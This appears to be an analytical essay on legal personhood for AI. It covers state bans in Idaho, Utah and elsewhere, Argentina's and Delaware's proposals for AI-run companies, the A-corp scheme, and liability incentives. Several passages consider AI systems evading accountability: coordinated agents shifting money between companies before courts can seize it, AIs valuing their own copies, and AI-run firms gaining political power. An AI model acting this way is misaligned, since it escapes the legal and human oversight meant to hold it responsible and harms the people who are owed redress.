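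Tammy Nichols, who sponsored the Idaho bill, said the farming industry had brought the issue to her. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", which could have included human beings and companies, so she added the word "nonhuman" and a clause protecting companies. Her example involving AI was a planned robot brothel in Texas whose robots, she said, were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this.

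Liebman argues that the statutes conflict with the leading theories of legal personhood, and that legislators use the concept to fight over who ought to matter. The votes support the second claim. Across the two states, Republicans backed the bills by 162 to 5 and Democrats opposed them by 34 to 3. The first claim is less clear, because if a legislature can make almost anything a person, as the Orthodox View allows, it can presumably also decline to. The Orthodox View does contradict Brooks's remark that personhood means being human "and that's it", but so does Utah's law, which recognises companies as persons.

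The ban may also be narrower than it looks. Utah senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. Utah could also set up a public body to hold water rights for the lake, as the Australian state of Victoria has done for its rivers. If Kurki is right that river persons are bodies of this kind, Utah could adopt most of New Zealand's arrangement without calling the lake a person. A human-run trust that paid to preserve an AI would probably also be lawful under the ban.

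*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) reports that at least four states prohibited AI personhood as of November 2026. It doesn't list the states with the figure, but Idaho, Utah, North Dakota and Tennessee would make four. Liebman counts only Idaho and Utah. North Dakota's 2023 law began as a ban, but legislators turned it into a definition for interpreting statutes. *Laws Shifting Circles* (Leshem, 2026) describes the law as narrowing who counts as a person. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a definition that excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

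Other bills copy Utah's. The Regulatory Review found the same eleven categories in bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and its sponsor attacked what he called an anti-development agenda. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill specifically about AI, whose sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that a law on AI in schools was one of the state's few AI rules.

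The Regulatory Review objects that none of these laws expires or requires a scientific review. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so the Review's claim that these laws close the question permanently is too strong. Without a deadline, though, the legislature may never look at the question again. The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing in part that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without reaching the merits.

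Tennessee's definition leaves out rivers and animals. Kentucky also has a proposal about AI. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI cannot be a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

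## Corporations, and the 2026 proposals for companies run by AI

A company has the broadest legal status of these precedents. Like a Hindu idol, it can own property and go to court, but it can also trade, borrow money, hire staff and own other companies. In 2026, officials in Argentina and Delaware proposed new kinds of company that AI would run.

### What incorporation does

Suppose two sisters own a company that delivers bread. The company owns the van, signs the lease on the bakery and can sue a café that doesn't pay. If one sister fails to repay a personal loan, her lender can try to claim her shares but can't take the van. If both sisters sell their shares, the lease continues.

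The company's driver carelessly hits a cyclist, and a court awards her 300,000. The company has no insurance and only 40,000. She can take all 40,000, but the sisters keep their houses and savings. This is limited liability, the rule that a company's owners lose at most what they put in. It encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run, but it also leaves some victims unpaid.

A court can sometimes look past the company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the veil. It might do so if the sisters had used the company for fraud, mixed its money with their own or deliberately left it with almost nothing. The cyclist can also sue the driver, since working for a company doesn't excuse his carelessness, but if an AI drives the van, she has no driver to sue.

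### Three designs for a company run by AI

Outsiders once could not tell whom to hold responsible for what a large business did, and AI agents now pose a similar problem. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the corporation solved the problem for businesses by giving people a registered name to sue, backed by assets. They want the same for AI agents, which already run businesses. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the employees.

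| | Argentina's bill | Delaware's draft | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | No duty to disclose the humans behind it | One human or Delaware business; during the trial, only a business | Humans, who must disclose their ownership |
| Who manages it | AI agents | An AI agent | AI systems holding a digital key |
| Who pays for harm | The company | The company, and in some cases its owner | The A-corp, and owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm |
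| Who can end it | The state, as with other companies | The owner, a court or the official running the trial | The state can revoke its credentials |

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. A company run by AI would have to say so in its charter and put "Automatizada" (automated) in its name. The bill would also replace the companies law in force since 1972, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). When the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented it to a Senate committee in June, it met with doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until August, when the governing party revived the committee debate, according to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026).

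Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, within a supervised trial. A committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide on each application. A test could last up to two years, and the Act would expire after three. AICs could test their services only on businesses and other organisations, because the definition of "counterparty" leaves out individuals, but a passer-by could still get hurt.

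The AI agent would manage the business, but the owner would keep some powers. Under the Delaware draft, only the owner could start a lawsuit in the AIC's name. However, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the plan, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

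The AIC would dissolve if its owner died, dissolved or went bankrupt, because it would then have no owner. This partly solves the problem of agents outliving their owners, but closing a company doesn't switch off its software. Applicants would have to swear that they can shut their agent down.

The draft also covers claims, such as fraud, that depend on what a defendant knew or intended. A court would presume that the agent knew anything it could derive from its abilities and training, and that it intended any consequences a prudent human would have foreseen. The court could then hold the company responsible without deciding whether software has a mind.

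The rules on the owner's liability are less clear. The owner is not personally liable for the AIC's debts just because it is the owner. But the owner must keep the AIC's assets above its total liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and creditors can enforce this duty. Taken literally, the duty cancels limited liability. If an AIC with 50,000 in assets owes an accident victim 1,000,000, the victim could demand that the owner make up the shortfall. A court might read the duty more narrowly, because otherwise limited liability would mean very little.

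The owner also loses protection by using the AIC for fraud, or by letting it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. If the AIC has too little capital, its owner is subject to the ordinary rules for piercing the corporate veil.

As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's legislature, according to Quinn. To pass, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, objected to the plan in October. Quinn also points out that the draft exempts many of the records companies would give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public might learn little from the trial.

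The A-corp, a scholarly proposal by Arbel and colleagues, includes the most detailed method for identifying which software is acting for the company. The government would issue each A-corp a secure digital certificate, and a contract or payment would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate. The AI manager could give a subordinate agent narrower powers, for example to buy supplies but not to take out a loan.

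The certificate provides thin identity by connecting each action to a human owner. Thick identity, meaning a stable agent with coherent goals, is supposed to develop on its own. An AI manager needs the A-corp's money and computing power, so it has reason to share control only with agents that want the same things. A-corps whose managers choose badly will waste their resources and fail.

But the A-corps that survive this process will be well coordinated, though not necessarily law-abiding. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of damages to keep them lawful. They also say their scheme can govern AIs that care about their own copies, as long as those copies are inside the same A-corp. But if two A-corps with different owners used agents with the same goals, one could take the risks and pass its money to the other before a court could seize it.

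### Whether a company needs people inside it

Companies have always acted through people, and critics think this is why it was safe to treat companies as persons. Lawrence Solum, an American legal theorist, considered a similar objection in 1992, when he asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. The objection was that a company's personhood is only a placeholder for the rights of human beings, and so would be no precedent for a machine.

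*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same point about duties, arguing that a company's legal responsibility "ultimately remains tethered to identifiable humans". Australian law, for example, treats anyone who takes part in a company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances as an officer. A person who runs a company therefore has an officer's duties even without the title.

An old reply is the realist theory of the corporation, which Chesterman describes as the view that companies gain some independent reality. A big company may well do something that none of its employees wanted. But people still have to carry out each step, and any of them can refuse, warn the police or be sent to prison. An AI manager could do without most of these people.

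Harari pointed out this difference at Davos in January 2026, when he said that AI can act for itself, unlike earlier non-human persons. He worries about how much AI can do, whereas Solaiman doubted that robots could do enough to be persons.

President Javier Milei defended the Argentine plan in the *Financial Times*. Harari attacked it days later, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Speaking for the government, Sturzenegger told senators there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe, according to Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*.

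In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, the A-corp's inventors agree with Milei on the principle and partly with Harari on the bill. They argue that AI agents are entering the economy anyway, so the choice is between anonymous agents and registered ones. Argentina's bill makes a company pay for harm its agents cause, but it includes no registry, digital keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim may not find out which company is responsible. The inventors would add all three, let the state revoke credentials, and require registration in fields such as finance and healthcare.

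This answers the part of Harari's objection about hidden agents, but not the part about power. An A-corp could register, disclose its owners, obey every law and still buy up a town's housing or outspend everyone else on lobbying. The state could dissolve it, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies therefore pose no special problem of control. But governments are often reluctant to close large companies that employ people and pay taxes.

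Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of AI, also want AI systems to be registered. Unlike the A-corp's inventors, they would keep natural persons in control of the systems. They would also require that a court can read and understand an AI's decisions, so that nobody can use the AI to avoid liability. Delaware's draft partly meets this requirement, since the AI manager must record each action it takes, but a list of actions doesn't explain why the manager chose them.

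### Cheap companies and shared defects

In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people would use AI persons to escape liability, and that the AI persons themselves might be impossible to hold to account.

Requiring the AI company to hold a small amount of money hardly changes its owner's incentives. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing 1,000,000 in harm, and a precaution that costs 5,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is 10,000, so the precaution is worth buying, and an owner who had to pay for all the harm would buy it. But if a company with 50,000 runs the agent and its owner has limited liability, the owner expects to lose only 1% of 50,000, or 500. He skips the precaution, and possible victims bear the other 9,500 of expected harm. He would buy it only if the company had more than 500,000 to lose.

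Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, studies this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He starts from the fact that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create. If an owner runs 20 of these agents in one company that holds 1,000,000, a single accident could wipe out the company, so he pays for the precautions. If he moves each agent into its own company with 50,000, the total capital stays the same, but he loses only 50,000 in an accident, so he drops all 20 precautions.

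Human businesses have done this too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting up the fleet was not enough by itself to make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. But each of his companies needed cabs and drivers, whereas copying an AI agent is nearly free.

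Zucca's other problem is that many AI companies would run on the same model. One defect could make all 20 agents cause accidents in the same week, with 20,000,000 in total harm. Even if the owner had kept them in one company, the victims would share only 1,000,000. Pooling the risk through insurance would help much less here, because insurance normally relies on most customers not having accidents at the same time.

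The model's developer can best prevent a shared defect, but Zucca finds that current liability rules make it bear only a small fraction of the harm. He compares the developer to a bank that bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such a bank keep at least 5% of the risk. An AI developer would have to cover nearly all the losses that the companies using its model couldn't pay, and if nobody could observe its safety work, it would have to bear all the harm from the model's defects.

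Copying the capital rules for insurers would not be enough either. Some require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive with 99.5% probability, which leaves out the worst 0.5% of outcomes. A shared defect with a 0.4% chance of appearing could fall entirely within that 0.5%. Preventing the defect would then not reduce the capital the developer must hold.

Zucca doesn't conclude that AI companies must have unlimited liability. He thinks limited liability could work under three conditions:

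- Courts add together the liability of all companies under common control.
- Developers pay for harm that defects in their models cause, and hold capital for it.
- Regulators judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

Delaware's draft only partly meets these conditions. Each AIC needs the committee's approval, which makes splitting a business slow during the trial, and the duty to top up capital might apply to an owner who tried it. But the draft doesn't combine the debts of AICs that share an owner, and it has no special rule for developers. A court could use an A-corp's ownership records to see which companies to combine, but it would still need a rule that allows it to combine them.

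### Whether a limited bundle stays limited

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs themselves a few of the private-law rights that companies have, namely the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make humans safer. They model humans and AIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. Contracts and property would give both sides something to gain from peace. They add that not all rights would have this effect, so it matters whether a legislature could grant only these.

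The history of American companies suggests it might not be able to. In 1819, the Supreme Court held in the *Dartmouth College* case that a corporation's charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite. In 1886, its chief justice announced that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection covered companies. In 1978, the Court let companies spend money on referendum campaigns, and in *Citizens United* (2010) it struck down a ban on their independent spending in federal elections.

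Companies have not gained every right, though. They can't vote, and in 1906 the Court refused them the privilege against self-incrimination. States also got around the *Dartmouth College* ruling by reserving the power, when they grant a charter, to change it later. Delaware's draft contains a clause reserving this kind of power.

The clause would be much less useful against the later rulings, because those rights came from judges interpreting the Constitution and a state legislature can't repeal them. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers corporate rights the best analogy for robot rights, and treats them as a warning because they have weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

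Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, fears that an AI would gain all these rights at once by running a company. Companies can donate to the political groups known as super PACs, so an AI running one could too. He expects the pressure for more rights to grow faster than it did for companies, since people see AI as human-like much more readily and an AI can argue its own case. Alexander and colleagues would reply that a company can never become a natural person, but Hoel's worry about elections depends only on rights that companies already have.

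Courts might not extend *Citizens United* to an AI manager's decisions. The Court described companies as associations of citizens, and an AIC with one corporate owner and no human manager hardly fits that description. But the Court also relied on the public's interest in hearing political speech, whoever the speaker is, and it rejected the idea that a state can make companies give up speech rights in return for the advantages of incorporation. Courts might therefore strike down a clause barring AICs from political spending. A rule requiring human approval for such spending might be easier to defend, because it would leave the owner free to speak.
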